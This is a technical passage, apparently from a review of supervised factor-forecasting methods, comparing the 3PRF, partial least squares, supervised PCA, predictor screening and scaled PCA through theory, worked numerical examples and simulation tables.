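Principal components recover the factor under the same condition. Supervision therefore does not let the 3PRF or PLS use a weaker factor than principal components can with the same data. It does let them find a relevant factor that ranks too low among the principal components, without estimating every irrelevant factor.

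Forecasters should check for both shrinkage and contamination, because each theory describes only one of them. Padha and Lee's limits exclude shrinkage by setting δ to zero, and Giglio and colleagues' example has no irrelevant factors to cause contamination.

For the credit factor that moves 11 of 122 series, with 671 months of data, N/(Tλ) is 0.07 and the shrinkage is about 6 percent. But if a strong irrelevant factor is also present, the chance-correlation term is $11/\sqrt{671}$, or 0.43, which is a much greater concern.

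According to *Estimating sufficient reductions of the predictors in abundant high-dimensional regressions* (2012), Chun and Keleş showed that the PLS coefficients are inconsistent unless N/T goes to zero. The formula for δ gives the same condition when only a fixed number of predictors are useful. If the number of useful predictors grows in proportion to N, δ shrinks like 1/T regardless of N. In line with this, Cook and Forzani found in *Partial least squares prediction in high-dimensional regression* (2019) that PLS predicts best when many predictors carry information about the target.

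The case for PLS is stronger when there are many targets. In *High-Dimensional Partial Least Squares*, Léger and Chatelain (2025) proved that for two large datasets that share some hidden factors, whenever a separate principal component analysis of each dataset detects all the shared factors, PLS also detects them and separates them more clearly from the noise. However, PLS can produce spurious components from patterns specific to one dataset. Their theory requires the number of targets to grow with the sample, so it does not cover forecasting inflation alone.

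### Targets that depend on individual predictors

So far the target has depended on the predictors only through the factors. A predictor's own movements may also matter. Building permits, for example, might help forecast housing starts even after accounting for the general state of the economy. Padha and Lee allow for this by adding a term to the target's equation:

$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_f' f_t + \gamma' e_t + \eta_{t+h}.$$

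Here $e_t$ holds the idiosyncratic components, $\gamma$ is zero for all but a few predictors, and $\eta$ is the unforecastable shock.

Principal components are unaffected, since they ignore the target. In the 3PRF, however, the target is the proxy, so the extra term corrupts some of the first-pass slopes. With one factor, the slope for predictor j converges to

$$c\,\lambda_j + d_j,$$

where c is the same for every predictor and $d_j$ is zero unless the predictor's idiosyncratic component is correlated with one that affects the target. More months of data do not shrink $d_j$. Only a larger number of uncorrupted predictors can dilute it.

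Padha and Lee show that the rates stay the same under four main restrictions:

- Only a fixed number of idiosyncratic components affect the target and the proxies, however large the panel.
- Each idiosyncratic component is correlated with only a fixed number of others.
- Predictors whose idiosyncratic components affect the target do not respond to the irrelevant factors.
- The number of months does not grow faster than the number of predictors.

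These restrictions protect strong factors better than weak ones. Four corrupted slopes matter little if the relevant factor moves all 122 series, but they could matter a lot if it moves only 11.

The corruption harms the estimate of the factor but not necessarily the forecast, because it gives extra weight to predictors that help forecast the target.

To use the remaining information, Padha and Lee add a step based on the LASSO, a regression that penalizes the sum of the absolute coefficients and so sets many of them to exactly zero:

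1. Run the 3PRF and keep its forecast errors.
2. Regress each predictor on the estimated factors and keep the residuals, which estimate the idiosyncratic components.
3. Run a LASSO regression of the forecast errors on these residuals.
4. Add the LASSO's prediction to the 3PRF forecast.

The residuals in step 2 contain errors from estimating the factors, so the LASSO needs a heavier penalty than usual, and its predictions converge more slowly. Padha and Lee's bound on the average squared error is of order $\sqrt{\ln N}$ times the 3PRF's rate. With 100 predictors and 100 months, this product is 0.21 when all factors are strong. It rises to 0.85 when $\alpha_f$ = 0.7 and $\alpha_g$ = 1, which is too large to guarantee much accuracy.

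Step 2 also requires the predictors that matter individually not to respond to irrelevant factors, because the 3PRF never estimates those factors and they remain in the residuals. This is a demanding assumption for macroeconomic data, since a series like building permits probably responds to several factors.

### Padha and Lee's simulations

Padha and Lee simulated one relevant factor, four irrelevant factors and 100 predictors. They estimated each method on 100 months, forecast the next 100, and repeated this 100 times. The target was the relevant factor plus a shock and the idiosyncratic components of four predictors. In the simplest design, with no correlation in the factors or the noise, the factor explains 39 percent of the target's variance, and adding the four components raises this to 61 percent. PCR used five principal components, and the 3PRF used the target as its only proxy.

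The paper makes a factor weak by multiplying its loadings by $100^{-0.3}$, or about 0.25. It calls this a strength of 0.7, but the squared loadings then sum to about $N^{0.4}$, so the strength is 0.4 by the definition in the paper's theorems. The table shows out-of-sample R² for the simplest design.

| Relevant factor | Irrelevant factors | PCR | 3PRF | LASSO alone | PCR + LASSO | 3PRF + LASSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
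| Strong | Strong | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Strong | Weak | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Weak | Weak | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Weak | Strong | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

When the relevant factor is weak and the irrelevant ones are strong, the 3PRF has almost no forecasting power, while PCR reaches 0.25. This agrees with the theory, since the relevant factor's strength of 0.4 is less than half the irrelevant factors' strength of 1.

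In Padha and Lee's nine simulation designs, which had different amounts of correlation in the factors and the noise, weakening the irrelevant factors never lowered PCR's R² by more than half a percentage point. These results do not support the claim that weak irrelevant factors slow PCR. In the simplest design, PCR's R² falls about 3 points short of the 39 percent that the factor explains, which is roughly the loss the OLS formula gives for estimating five coefficients from 100 months. The 3PRF pulled ahead because it improved when the irrelevant factors became weaker.

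The 3PRF has a larger advantage over PCR when the noise is correlated across neighboring predictors, probably because principal components capture this correlation as if it came from factors. When all factors are weak and the noise is correlated, PCR's R² is between 0.04 and 0.07 and the 3PRF's is between 0.21 and 0.25, although the two methods have the same rate in theory.

These designs also show that corrupted slopes can help. In one design with a strong relevant factor, weak irrelevant factors and correlated noise, the 3PRF had an R² of 0.40, although the relevant factor alone explains about 36 percent of the target's variance. The corrupted slopes must have brought in some of the information in the idiosyncratic components.

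The LASSO step raised the 3PRF's R² in every row of the table, with the largest gain in the last row, from 0.04 to 0.37. But the LASSO alone reached 0.35 there, so the factor step contributed little. The four idiosyncratic components explain only 22 percent of the target's variance, so the LASSO must also have picked up the relevant factor that the 3PRF missed.

Adding the LASSO can also make a forecast worse. With 200 predictors and strong factors, it raised the 3PRF's R² from 0.37 to 0.50 but lowered PCR's from 0.37 to 0.25. Padha and Lee found that the LASSO selected many more predictors whose idiosyncratic components had no effect on the target after PCR than after the 3PRF.

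The design favors combining the 3PRF with the LASSO, because Padha and Lee set the loadings on the irrelevant factors to zero for the four predictors that matter individually. Real data may not have this structure, though the LASSO step also improved every 3PRF forecast in their application to US quarterly data.

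## Selecting predictors before extracting factors

Partial least squares gives each useless predictor a small weight, and in a large panel these weights together add a lot of noise. Supervised PCA instead keeps only the predictors most closely related to the target and takes principal components of that subset.

The idea of selecting predictors first comes from medicine. Bair and Tibshirani used it in 2004 to predict cancer patients' survival from gene measurements, and with Hastie and Paul they turned it into a general forecasting method in 2006. Bai and Ng brought it to macroeconomics in 2008 under the name "targeted predictors". According to Giglio and colleagues, Bai and Ng found that it improved forecasts but gave no theory to explain why.

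### One round of selection

With one factor, the original method has four steps:

1. Compute the covariance of each predictor with the target h months ahead.
2. Keep the predictors whose covariance, ignoring its sign, is at least some cutoff c.
3. Take the first principal component of the predictors that remain.
4. Regress the target on this component, then apply the weights and the coefficient to the latest data.

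If there are several factors, the forecaster extracts several components from the same subset in step 3. Bai and Ng also tried choosing the predictors with a penalized regression such as the LASSO.

In the earlier panel of 2,000 predictors and 60 months, dropping the 1,900 useless predictors raised the forecast from 75 to 98 percent of its proper size. The selection doesn't have to be perfect. If it kept 100 of the useless predictors, the forecast would still be 97 percent of its proper size.

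How well selection works depends on how noisy the target is. In this panel, a useful predictor has a true covariance of 1 with the target, while a useless one covaries with it only by chance. The table gives a rough calculation for a forecaster who keeps the 100 predictors with the largest covariances.

| Share of the target's variance that the factor explains | Typical chance covariance of a useless predictor | Useful predictors among the 100 kept |
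|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.13 | 100 |
| 50% | 0.18 | 99 |
| 25% | 0.26 | 88 |
| 10% | 0.41 | 57 |

In the last row, the selection step keeps 43 useless predictors because their noise happened to match the target's past. The principal component limits their effect because it weights predictors by how they move with one another, and the target only determines which predictors are included. PLS would weight them by their inflated covariances with the target.

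### Two panels in which one round fails

Giglio and colleagues write that the theory of Bair and his co-authors assumes that predictors uncorrelated with the target are pure noise for forecasting. They give two examples of how this assumption can easily be false when there is more than one factor. The numbers and economic labels below are added for illustration. All factors are uncorrelated and have variance one, and all nonzero loadings are 1.

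A strong factor can make every predictor look useful. Suppose growth moves all 2,000 predictors, credit moves only 20 of them, and the target is growth plus credit. The 20 series that credit moves then have a covariance of 2 with the target, and the other 1,980 have a covariance of 1. A cutoff of 0.5 therefore keeps nearly the whole panel, and credit remains as weak as before. With 60 months of data and noise of variance one, the credit part of the forecast is about 37 percent of the size it should be.

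A stricter cutoff of 1.7 would keep mostly the credit series. These respond equally to growth and credit, so their principal component is growth plus credit, which happens to be the target here. If the target depended on growth and credit in any other proportion, the forecast would be wrong.

In the other example, the selection discards data that the forecaster needs. Suppose half of the series describe factories and respond equally to home and foreign demand, and the other half describe shipping and respond only to foreign demand. The target depends only on home demand. Both factors are strong, so ordinary principal components would recover them. However, the selection drops the shipping series because they have no covariance with the target. From the remaining factory series, the forecaster can extract only the sum of home and foreign demand, which explains half of the target's variance.

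The shipping series are useless on their own but valuable together with the factory series, because they measure the foreign demand that the forecaster needs to subtract.

### Selecting, extracting and projecting in turn

Giglio and colleagues solve both problems by extracting one factor at a time and choosing a new subset for each. Their algorithm works as follows, with q the share of predictors kept in each round:

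1. Regress the target and every predictor on the observed variables that enter the forecast directly, such as a constant and the target's latest value. Keep the residuals.
2. Compute the covariance of each predictor with the target h months ahead, and select the qN predictors with the largest covariances, ignoring signs.
3. Take the first principal component of the selected predictors.
4. Regress the target and all N predictors, including those not selected, on this component, and replace them with the residuals. This is the projection step.
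5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, and stop when fewer than qN predictors have a covariance of at least c with what remains of the target.
6. Apply the weights from every round to the latest predictors, multiply by the coefficients from step 4, and add the contribution of the observed variables.

The weights come only from months with known outcomes, as in the fixed-weight version of PCR. With several targets, the forecaster ranks each predictor by its largest covariance with any target. If the predictors have different scales, selecting by correlation works better in practice than selecting by covariance.

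The table shows the true covariances in the two examples. In the first round of the growth and credit example, the forecaster keeps every predictor with a covariance above 0.5.

| Panel | Series | Covariance with the target, round 1 | Covariance with the target, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth and credit | 20 credit series | 2 | 0.98 |
| Growth and credit | 1,980 other series | 1 | −0.01 |
| Home and foreign demand | Factory series | 1 | 0 |
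| Home and foreign demand | Shipping series | 0 | −0.5 |

For growth and credit, the first component of the nearly complete panel is almost exactly growth. Projecting it out leaves credit in the target, credit plus noise in the 20 credit series, and mostly noise in the rest. The credit series are then easy to find in the next round, because chance covariances are only about 0.13. The credit part of the forecast rises from 37 to 98 percent of its proper size, although averaging only 20 series leaves some noise in it.

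For home and foreign demand, the first round selects the factory series and extracts home plus foreign demand. The regression coefficient is ½, so the target that remains is (home − foreign)/2. The factory series are now pure noise, but the shipping series still contain (foreign − home)/2. They have become useful, and the next round selects them and extracts foreign minus home demand. Adding the two rounds gives

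$$\tfrac12(\text{home}+\text{foreign})+\tfrac12(\text{home}-\text{foreign})=\text{home},$$

which is the right forecast. This works only because step 4 projects the factor out of the shipping series too, although the first round did not select them.

Giglio and colleagues also considered a fixed cutoff for the covariances, which would let each round keep a different number of predictors. This could estimate the stronger factors more precisely, but the forecast's accuracy depends on the weakest factor it uses. They prefer to keep a fixed number of predictors because the forecasts were less sensitive to that number than to the cutoff.

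Others had already used selection and extraction together. *Iterative Supervised Principal Components* combines variable screening with dimension reduction to shrink a dataset to a size that Bayesian prediction methods can handle. Giglio and colleagues use the same cycle of selection, extraction and projection in finance to pick the portfolios most exposed to the risk under study.

### A subset in which every factor is strong

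The main assumption behind the iterated method is that some subset of N0 predictors exists in which every factor is strong, and that N0 grows without limit as the panel grows. N0 may be a tiny share of N, and the assumption puts almost no restriction on the loadings outside the subset. Inside the subset, the noise ratio from earlier, N/(Tλ), becomes

$$\frac{N_0}{T\lambda_0},$$

where $\lambda_0$ measures the strength of the weakest factor within the subset. Since $\lambda_0$ grows in proportion to N0, this ratio shrinks like 1/T however many useless predictors the full panel contains.

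The forecaster doesn't need to know which predictors belong to the subset, and there may be many such subsets. In the growth and credit example, the 20 credit series and any 20 others would form one. The credit series alone would not, because growth and credit have identical loadings in those series. If each factor is strong in a separate group of predictors, pooling an equal number from each group gives a subset in which all the factors are strong.

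The method also requires the factors and forecast errors to behave regularly over time, and the idiosyncratic components to be only weakly correlated across predictors and months. These conditions are similar to the usual ones for principal components, but they must also hold within subsets of the panel.

A more awkward assumption is that the true covariance of the last predictor selected exceeds that of the first one rejected by a fixed proportion, even in a very large panel. Giglio and colleagues need this to prove that, with enough data, selecting on the noisy sample covariances gives exactly the same predictors as selecting on the true ones. Otherwise the selection would depend on the same noise that later enters the principal component.

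They call this assumption mild, but it is hard to satisfy exactly. If the loadings vary smoothly across predictors, neighbors in the ranking get closer together as the panel grows, and the gap disappears. This happens in their simulations, where the loadings come from a normal distribution, yet the method still works well. The assumption is therefore probably stronger than the result needs.

### Why the forecast converges

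Under these assumptions, Giglio and colleagues prove in their first theorem that each factor the algorithm extracts is consistent. Its error, measured as the sine of the angle between the estimated factor and the space of the true factors, is at most of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{qN}}+\frac{1}{T}.$$

The first term is the noise that remains after averaging qN predictors, and the second comes from having a limited number of months. For principal components with strong factors, the rate has the same form with N in place of qN. With 60 months of data and constants left out, the rate is 0.12 for 100 selected predictors and 0.04 for 2,000 predictors that all respond to the factor. Selection therefore loses some precision when the factor is strong in the whole panel.

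The theorem restricts both tuning parameters. The number of predictors selected, qN, must grow, but more slowly than N0, so that they fit inside a subset where the factors are strong. The cutoff c must shrink to zero, because otherwise the algorithm might stop while the target still contained something predictable. But it must stay well above the covariances that chance and earlier estimation errors produce, which means it must shrink more slowly than

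$$\sqrt{\ln(NT)}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{qN}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right).$$

The total number of predictors, N, enters these conditions only through a logarithm. With 60 months of data, enlarging the panel from 200 to 2,000 predictors raises ln(NT) from 9.4 to 11.7. N can therefore grow much faster than T. By contrast, the ratio N/(Tλ), which determines whether principal components work, is proportional to N.

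The second theorem states that the forecast converges to the infeasible best forecast. The argument starts from the point at which the algorithm stops. By then, fewer than qN predictors have a covariance of c or more with what remains of the target. Within the subset of N0 predictors, the average squared covariance is therefore at most of order

$$\frac{qN}{N_0}+c^2,$$

and both terms go to zero. But every factor is strong in that subset. If the rest of the target still depended on any factor, a good share of these predictors would have sizable covariances with it, and the average could not go to zero. The algorithm must therefore have already extracted everything about the factors that helps predict the target.

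The algorithm may miss some factors, since the first theorem guarantees only that the number it finds is no larger than the true number. A missed factor does no harm in the limit, because it is unrelated to what remains of the target after the extracted factors are removed, so its coefficient in the forecast would be zero. Extracting an irrelevant factor also does no harm in the limit, though in a finite sample it adds an unnecessary coefficient to the forecast.

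However, a factor can have a zero coefficient in the target's equation and still be necessary for the forecast. Foreign demand is an example, because the factory series mix it with home demand. The algorithm recovers foreign demand because of this mixing, so the forecaster doesn't need to know in advance that it matters. A valid interval around the forecast requires recovering all the factors, which takes a stronger assumption that a later section covers.

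### Simulated gains from selection

The simulations by Giglio and colleagues that earlier sections used for principal components and PLS also included supervised PCA. The target is the sum of the third of three independent factors, 0.2 times the target's previous value, and a shock with variance one. The predictors' loadings on the first two factors are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Each predictor's loading on the third factor is drawn from the same distribution with probability a. Otherwise, it is negligible, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.1.

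They set a to 0.5 with 200 predictors and to 0.05 with 2,000, so about 100 predictors respond appreciably to the third factor in both panels. The noise variance averages about 3.25 and is uneven over time. The table gives each method's mean squared distance from the infeasible best forecast, averaged over 1,000 simulations, with settings chosen by cross-validation on the available data.

| Months | Predictors | Supervised PCA | PLS | PCR |
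|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| 60 | 2,000 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 120 | 200 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 120 | 2,000 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

In the larger panel with 60 months, supervised PCA's error is 46 percent lower than PCR's and 35 percent lower than PLS's. With 200 predictors, half of which respond to the third factor, supervised PCA has little to discard and does about as well as PCR.

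Selection also removes only part of the error added by the extra 1,800 predictors. Its error in the larger panel is still more than twice its error in the smaller one, because it is hard to select predictors using 60 noisy months of data. An unexposed predictor's chance covariance with the target is typically about 0.42, while the median size of an exposed predictor's true covariance is 0.67. By a rough calculation, keeping every predictor with a covariance above 1 would select about 36 exposed predictors and 32 unexposed ones.

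In another version, Giglio and colleagues forecast three targets at once, each of which depends on its own past and a different factor. With 60 months of data, the error for the target that depends on the third factor was as follows.

| Predictors | Supervised PCA | PLS | PCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Supervised PCA's error barely rises as useless predictors are added to the panel. With 2,000 predictors, its error is lower than the 0.36 it had with a single target, probably because the other two targets help it find and remove the two strong factors, which otherwise add noise to the covariances. For the two targets that depend on strong factors, PCR is slightly better, with errors of 0.12 and 0.11 compared with 0.14 and 0.13 for supervised PCA.

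The design suits selection well. The third factor is weak because it does not affect most predictors, but those it does affect respond to it as much as to the strong factors.

### Selecting predictors that respond to any factor

Selecting predictors by their link to the target mixes two questions, whether a predictor responds to the factors and whether those factors help forecast the target. In *Selecting the Relevant Variables for Factor Estimation in a Factor-Augmented VAR Model*, Chao and Swanson (2022) argue for first keeping every predictor that responds to any factor, since each one makes the factor estimates more precise, and then judging the factors' relevance in the forecasting regression. Their model is a vector autoregression, a system in which several observed series and the hidden factors all depend on one another's past values.

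Their test for a predictor works in four steps:

1. Divide the sample into short blocks of consecutive months.
2. In each block b, multiply the predictor by the next month's value of one of the observed series, and add up the products to get $A_b$. The forecaster can leave out the last few months of each block to reduce the dependence between blocks.
3. Compute

$$S=\frac{\left|\sum_b A_b\right|}{\sqrt{\sum_b A_b^2}}.$$

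4. Take the largest S, or a weighted average, across the observed series, and keep the predictor if it is at least $\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\varphi/(2N)\right)$.

Here $\varphi$ is a small number that shrinks as N grows, and Chao and Swanson recommend $\varphi = N^{-0.4}$. With this choice, the cutoff is about 3.2 for 122 predictors and 4.2 for 2,000.

The statistic is self-normalized, meaning it divides the sum by a measure of scale computed from the same blocks. This protects against extreme observations, which are common in financial data. If one month of turmoil makes a single $A_b$ far larger than the others, an ordinary covariance could be huge, but S would be close to 1 and the predictor would fail the test. The theory can therefore allow much heavier tails than theories based on ordinary covariances usually do.

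Chao and Swanson prove that the probability of keeping any useless predictor and the probability of dropping any useful one both go to zero. But a conventional test with a fixed 5 percent error rate would keep about 95 of the 1,900 useless predictors in the panel of 2,000. That does little harm when 100 predictors are useful, but if the useful ones make up a shrinking share of a growing panel, the false positives will eventually far outnumber them.

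In simulations with the recommended $\varphi$, 100 predictors and 100 periods, the version that takes the largest S kept about 0.5 to 1.1 percent of the useless predictors and dropped 0.4 to 1.3 percent of the useful ones. The error rates depended on how many periods of each block it used. With 1,000 predictors and 600 periods, it never dropped a useful predictor. The conditions were favorable because half of the predictors responded to the factor, all with a loading of 1.

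The test needs a reasonably long sample. With B blocks, S cannot exceed $\sqrt{B}$, however strong the relation. A sample of 60 months has 12 blocks of five months, so S is at most 3.5, and with 2,000 predictors none could pass the cutoff of 4.2. With 671 months and 12-month blocks, the maximum is about 7.4, which is high enough.

The forecaster can also use N1, the number of predictors that pass, to compute N/(N1·T), which estimates the ratio that determines whether ordinary principal components would work on the full panel.

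Zhang (2024) objects in *Weak Factors and Supervised Principal Components* that Chao and Swanson, like Bair and his co-authors, assume that all factors have about the same strength and that every important predictor is correlated with the target. The objection matters in both earlier examples. Chao and Swanson's test would correctly keep all 2,000 predictors, since they all respond to growth, and the credit factor would stay as weak as before. The shipping series would pass only if some observed series in the system were related to foreign demand. But the test uses every observed series, so it is less likely to miss the shipping series than a selection based on one target.

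Wei and Zhang first extract components from all the predictors and then discard the small loadings. This is quick because it needs only one principal component analysis, but it cannot help if that analysis has failed to recover the factor.

### Selecting rows and columns

Sometimes the predictors form a table in every period, such as the same indicators for many countries. A factor may then affect only some countries and only some indicators. Hou, Gao and Tsay (2026), in *Supervised Factor-Augmented Matrix Regression with Weak Factors*, show that indicators that do not respond to the factor make it harder to estimate how strongly each country responds. Countries that do not respond likewise make it harder to estimate the response of each indicator.

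Their method uses the target to select whole rows and columns:

1. Measure how closely each row is related to the target, using all the columns, and keep the informative rows.
2. Measure how closely each column is related to the target, using only the rows kept.
3. Extract the factors from the smaller table that remains, in which they are strong.

The forecaster can also start with the columns. Pooling a whole row or column makes the selection easier. Suppose there are 50 countries and 40 indicators, so 2,000 predictors, and the factor moves the same 10 indicators in each of 10 countries. There are 60 months of data, the loadings and the noise variance are 1, and the target equals the factor. If the forecaster scores each country by its sum of squared covariances with the target, a country that responds to the factor scores about 10.7 and one that does not scores about 0.7, a ratio of about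 16. If the forecaster then scores each indicator using only the 10 selected countries, an informative indicator scores about 10.2 and a useless one about 0.17, a ratio of about 60.

Hou and colleagues prove that the procedure selects exactly the right rows and columns in large samples, and that the factor estimates then converge faster and under weaker conditions than those from the full table. The proof assumes the signal has this rectangular structure. If credit showed up in different indicators in different countries, the method would have to keep many useless cells to cover the useful ones. The method also requires each informative row and column to be visibly related to the target, so it could still drop a block like the shipping series.

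### Factors that selection cannot recover

Selecting predictors cannot consistently recover an extremely weak factor, because some noise remains even if the forecaster picks exactly the few series that the factor moves. Giglio and colleagues therefore warn that their procedure may miss such factors.

Selection may still help in a particular panel, such as the earlier one with 2,000 predictors and 60 months, where principal components could not recover a factor that moved only five series. If the target follows the factor closely, those five series will have covariances with the target of about 1, while the others will have at most about 0.5, so the forecaster could easily pick out the five.

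If a factor has small loadings on every predictor, there is no subset in which it is strong. For example, the factor from earlier has a loading of 0.15 on all 122 series. Averaging all the series leaves noise with 0.36 times the factor's variance, while averaging only 20 of them leaves noise with 2.2 times its variance. Discarding predictors makes the estimate much worse here, because each one contains a little information about the factor.

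For such a factor, the forecaster needs to keep all the predictors and change their weights, as scaled PCA does. Hounyo and Li combine selection with scaling by first scaling each predictor by its slope in predicting the target and then selecting a subset of the scaled predictors.

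## Scaling predictors by their link to the target

Scaled PCA keeps all the predictors and gives more weight to those that have forecast the target better on their own, whereas supervised PCA either keeps a predictor or drops it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2019) devised the method in *Scaled PCA* to forecast bond returns, and found that PLS and selection followed by PCA gave similar results there. The journal version, *Scaled PCA* (2022), presents it as a general forecasting method.

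### Scaled PCA step by step

1. Standardize each predictor and regress the target h months ahead on that predictor alone, with a constant. Keep the slope.
2. Multiply each predictor by its slope.
3. Take the principal components of all N scaled predictors, without standardizing them again, which would undo step 2.
4. Forecast from the leading components, as in PCR.

The product in step 2 is the forecast from that predictor alone, apart from a constant. Scaled PCA therefore extracts the common movement among N single-predictor forecasts.

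Suppose there are ten standardized predictors and 100 months of data. Seven have a loading of 0.8 on growth, three have a loading of 0.8 on credit, and the target is credit itself. The credit predictors have slopes of 0.8. The growth predictors have true slopes of zero, but their estimated slopes are typically about 0.1 in size by chance. The table uses 0.1 for all seven and ignores other chance correlations.

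| Component | Variance before scaling | Rank | Variance after scaling | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | 4.84 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| Credit | 2.28 | 2 | 1.46 | 1 |
| Noise in the credit series (two components) | 0.36 | 3 or lower | 0.23 | 2 and 3 |

A forecaster who keeps one component would get growth from ordinary PCA and credit from scaled PCA.

Scaling changes the ranking only because the slopes differ in size. If all the true slopes have the same size, scaling only adds estimation error. This happens with the factor that has a loading of 0.15 on all 122 series, if the target depends only on that factor. In the earlier panel, where an irrelevant factor has loadings of 0.6 and the relevant one has loadings of 0.3 or −0.3, every slope is 0.3 or −0.3, so the irrelevant factor still ranks first after scaling. PLS would find the relevant factor immediately, because the irrelevant one cancels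 when the predictors are summed with their slopes as weights.

### When the factors are weak

The appendix to *Scaled PCA* gives the error in the factors that scaled PCA estimates when their squared loadings sum to about $N^{\alpha}$. It is of order

$$\frac{1}{N^{\alpha/2}}+\frac{1}{T}+\frac{N^{1-\alpha}}{T^2}.$$

The last term is the noise from predictors that the factor does not affect. For ordinary PCA this term is $N^{1-\alpha}/T$, so scaling divides it by $T$. In the earlier panel, with 100 useful predictors out of 2,000 and 60 months of data, scaling reduces this term from 0.33 to 0.006.

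The slope affects a predictor's final weight twice, because scaling multiplies the series by its slope and principal components then give smaller series less weight. In this panel, a useful predictor has a slope of 0.5, while a useless one has a slope of about 0.13 by chance. The useless predictor's final weight is about 0.01 times that of a useful one, compared with 0.13 times in ordinary PCA.

The appendix proves that the scaled forecast is more accurate in large samples if $N^{1-\alpha/2}/T$ grows without limit. For a factor of strength 1/2, this ratio is 5 with 2,000 predictors and 60 months, but only 0.05 with 122 predictors and 671 months. The theorem is therefore relevant to very wide panels with short histories but has little relevance to a panel like FRED-MD.

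### When the factors are strong

When factors are strong and enough components are used, both methods are consistent, and the better one depends on which predictors are noisy. Hounyo and Li compare scaling to weighted regression. A standardized predictor with a large loading usually has little noise, so giving it extra weight tends to make the factor estimate more precise.

For example, suppose half the predictors have a loading of 0.9 and noise variance of 0.19, and the other half have a loading of 0.3 and noise variance of 0.91. The most precise average gives a predictor in the first half 14 times the weight of one in the second, while PCA gives it 3 times the weight and scaled PCA 27 times. The noise variance of the scaled PCA estimate is 21 percent lower than that of the PCA estimate. If instead the loadings are the same but all the predictors have noise variance of 0.19, because other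 factors account for the rest of the variation in the second half, PCA already gives the most precise average. Scaling then raises the noise variance by 9 percent.

Simulations with strong factors therefore give mixed results. According to Hounyo and Li, scaled PCA forecast more accurately than PCA in about 70 percent of the cases that Huang and colleagues simulated. *Determining the number of scaled PCA factors* (Benhaiem, 2023) describes the design Huang and colleagues used, in which two factors drive the predictors and the target is one of those factors plus noise. They compared median squared forecast errors, and also tried one component too many and one too few. Scaled PCA was the more accurate method more often when the factors were weak.

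A separate result covers a forecaster who keeps just one component when there is one relevant and one irrelevant factor. Let $\phi_i$ and $\psi_i$ be predictor i's loadings on the two. In large samples, the share of the predictable variance that the forecast captures simplifies to

$$\frac12\left(1\pm\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+4\xi^2}}\right),\qquad \xi=\frac{\sum\phi_i\psi_i}{\sum(\phi_i^2-\psi_i^2)},$$

with a plus sign if the relevant factor has the larger sum of squared loadings and a minus sign if it has the smaller. For scaled PCA, multiply both of a predictor's loadings by $\phi_i$ first.

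Huang and colleagues prove that scaling helps if all predictors have the same noise variance, one of the two factors affects every predictor more than the other factor does, and the products $\phi_i\psi_i$ all have the same sign. The first two panels in this table meet these conditions, but the third does not.

| Loadings on the relevant and irrelevant factors | PCA, one component | Scaled PCA, one component |
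|---|---|---|
| Half 0.8 and 0.1, half 0.7 and 0.4 | 90% | 92% |
| Half 0.1 and 0.8, half 0.4 and 0.7 | 10% | 23% |
| A quarter 0.9 and 0.3, the rest 0.3 and −0.3 | 100% | 92% |

In the second panel, scaling helps, but the forecast is still poor. Keeping a second component would help far more. In the third, ordinary PCA forecasts perfectly because the negative loadings of the weaker series exactly offset the irrelevant factor in the stronger ones. Scaling shrinks the weaker series, so they no longer offset it.

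Predictors can also be weighted by the slope's t-statistic or by the slope from a median regression, both of which van Doorn (2023) tried in a bachelor's thesis, *Scaled PCA*. T-statistics favor the best predictors more strongly than slopes do. With simple standard errors, predictors whose correlations with the target are 0.9 and 0.3 have slopes in a ratio of 3 and t-statistics in a ratio of 6.6. In van Doorn's simulations, the t-statistic was the most accurate with normal errors, and the median regression worked best with a few extreme outliers. The ordinary slope did consistently well, including with heavy-tailed errors.

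### Do useless predictors still add up?

Hounyo and Li object that scaled PCA never gives a useless predictor a slope of exactly zero. Chance slopes are of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, and with enough useless predictors the noise accumulates. They prove that if a factor moves N0 predictors and

$$\frac{N}{N_0T^2}\;\longrightarrow\;\kappa>0,$$

the estimated factor is generally inconsistent. If the noise has constant variance and is independent over time, the factor is right but the forecast converges to only 1/(1+κ) of its proper size. This is the same shrinkage as in PCR, with T² in place of T.

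Huang and colleagues assume that this ratio goes to zero, so the two papers do not contradict each other. In a typical panel of 2,000 predictors and 60 months, κ is only 0.006 if 100 predictors are useful and 0.03 if 20 are.

But the formula understates the loss. It seems to omit two effects. The slopes have already fitted the noise that the components then fit again, and noise in a useful predictor lowers its slope. The third column of percentages is a rough calculation that includes both.

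| Useful predictors out of 2,000 | PCR | Scaled PCA, by the formula | Scaled PCA, rough calculation | PCA on the useful predictors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 75% | 99% | 93% | 98% |
| 20 | 38% | 97% | 74% | 98% |

Each figure is the forecast's size as a share of its proper size. Scaling removes most of the shrinkage, but the objection matters for a factor that moves only 20 predictors.

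Strong irrelevant factors cause more trouble. Suppose an irrelevant factor moves all 2,000 predictors, with loadings of 1 or −1 that are unrelated to the relevant factor's loadings. Before scaling, its sum of squared loadings is 20 times that of the relevant factor, which moves only 100 predictors. Scaling reduces this ratio to about 2.4. The ratio stays above 1 partly because the irrelevant factor also moves the 100 useful predictors, and partly because it is correlated with the target by chance. The relevant factor is now easy to distinguish from the noise, but it still ranks second, so the forecaster has to keep at least two components.

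### Scaling, then selecting

Supervised scaled PCA combines the two methods. Hounyo and Li proposed it without a theory in *Forecasting economic time series in the presence of weak factors* (2026), and supplied the theory in their later study of mixed-frequency data:

1. Multiply each predictor by its slope, as in scaled PCA. Do this once.
2. Run the iterated selection algorithm of supervised PCA on the scaled predictors instead of the original ones.
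3. Regress the target on all the components that the algorithm extracts.

In the 2026 paper they also report that first dropping weak predictors with a penalized regression, such as the elastic net, improved the forecasts considerably.

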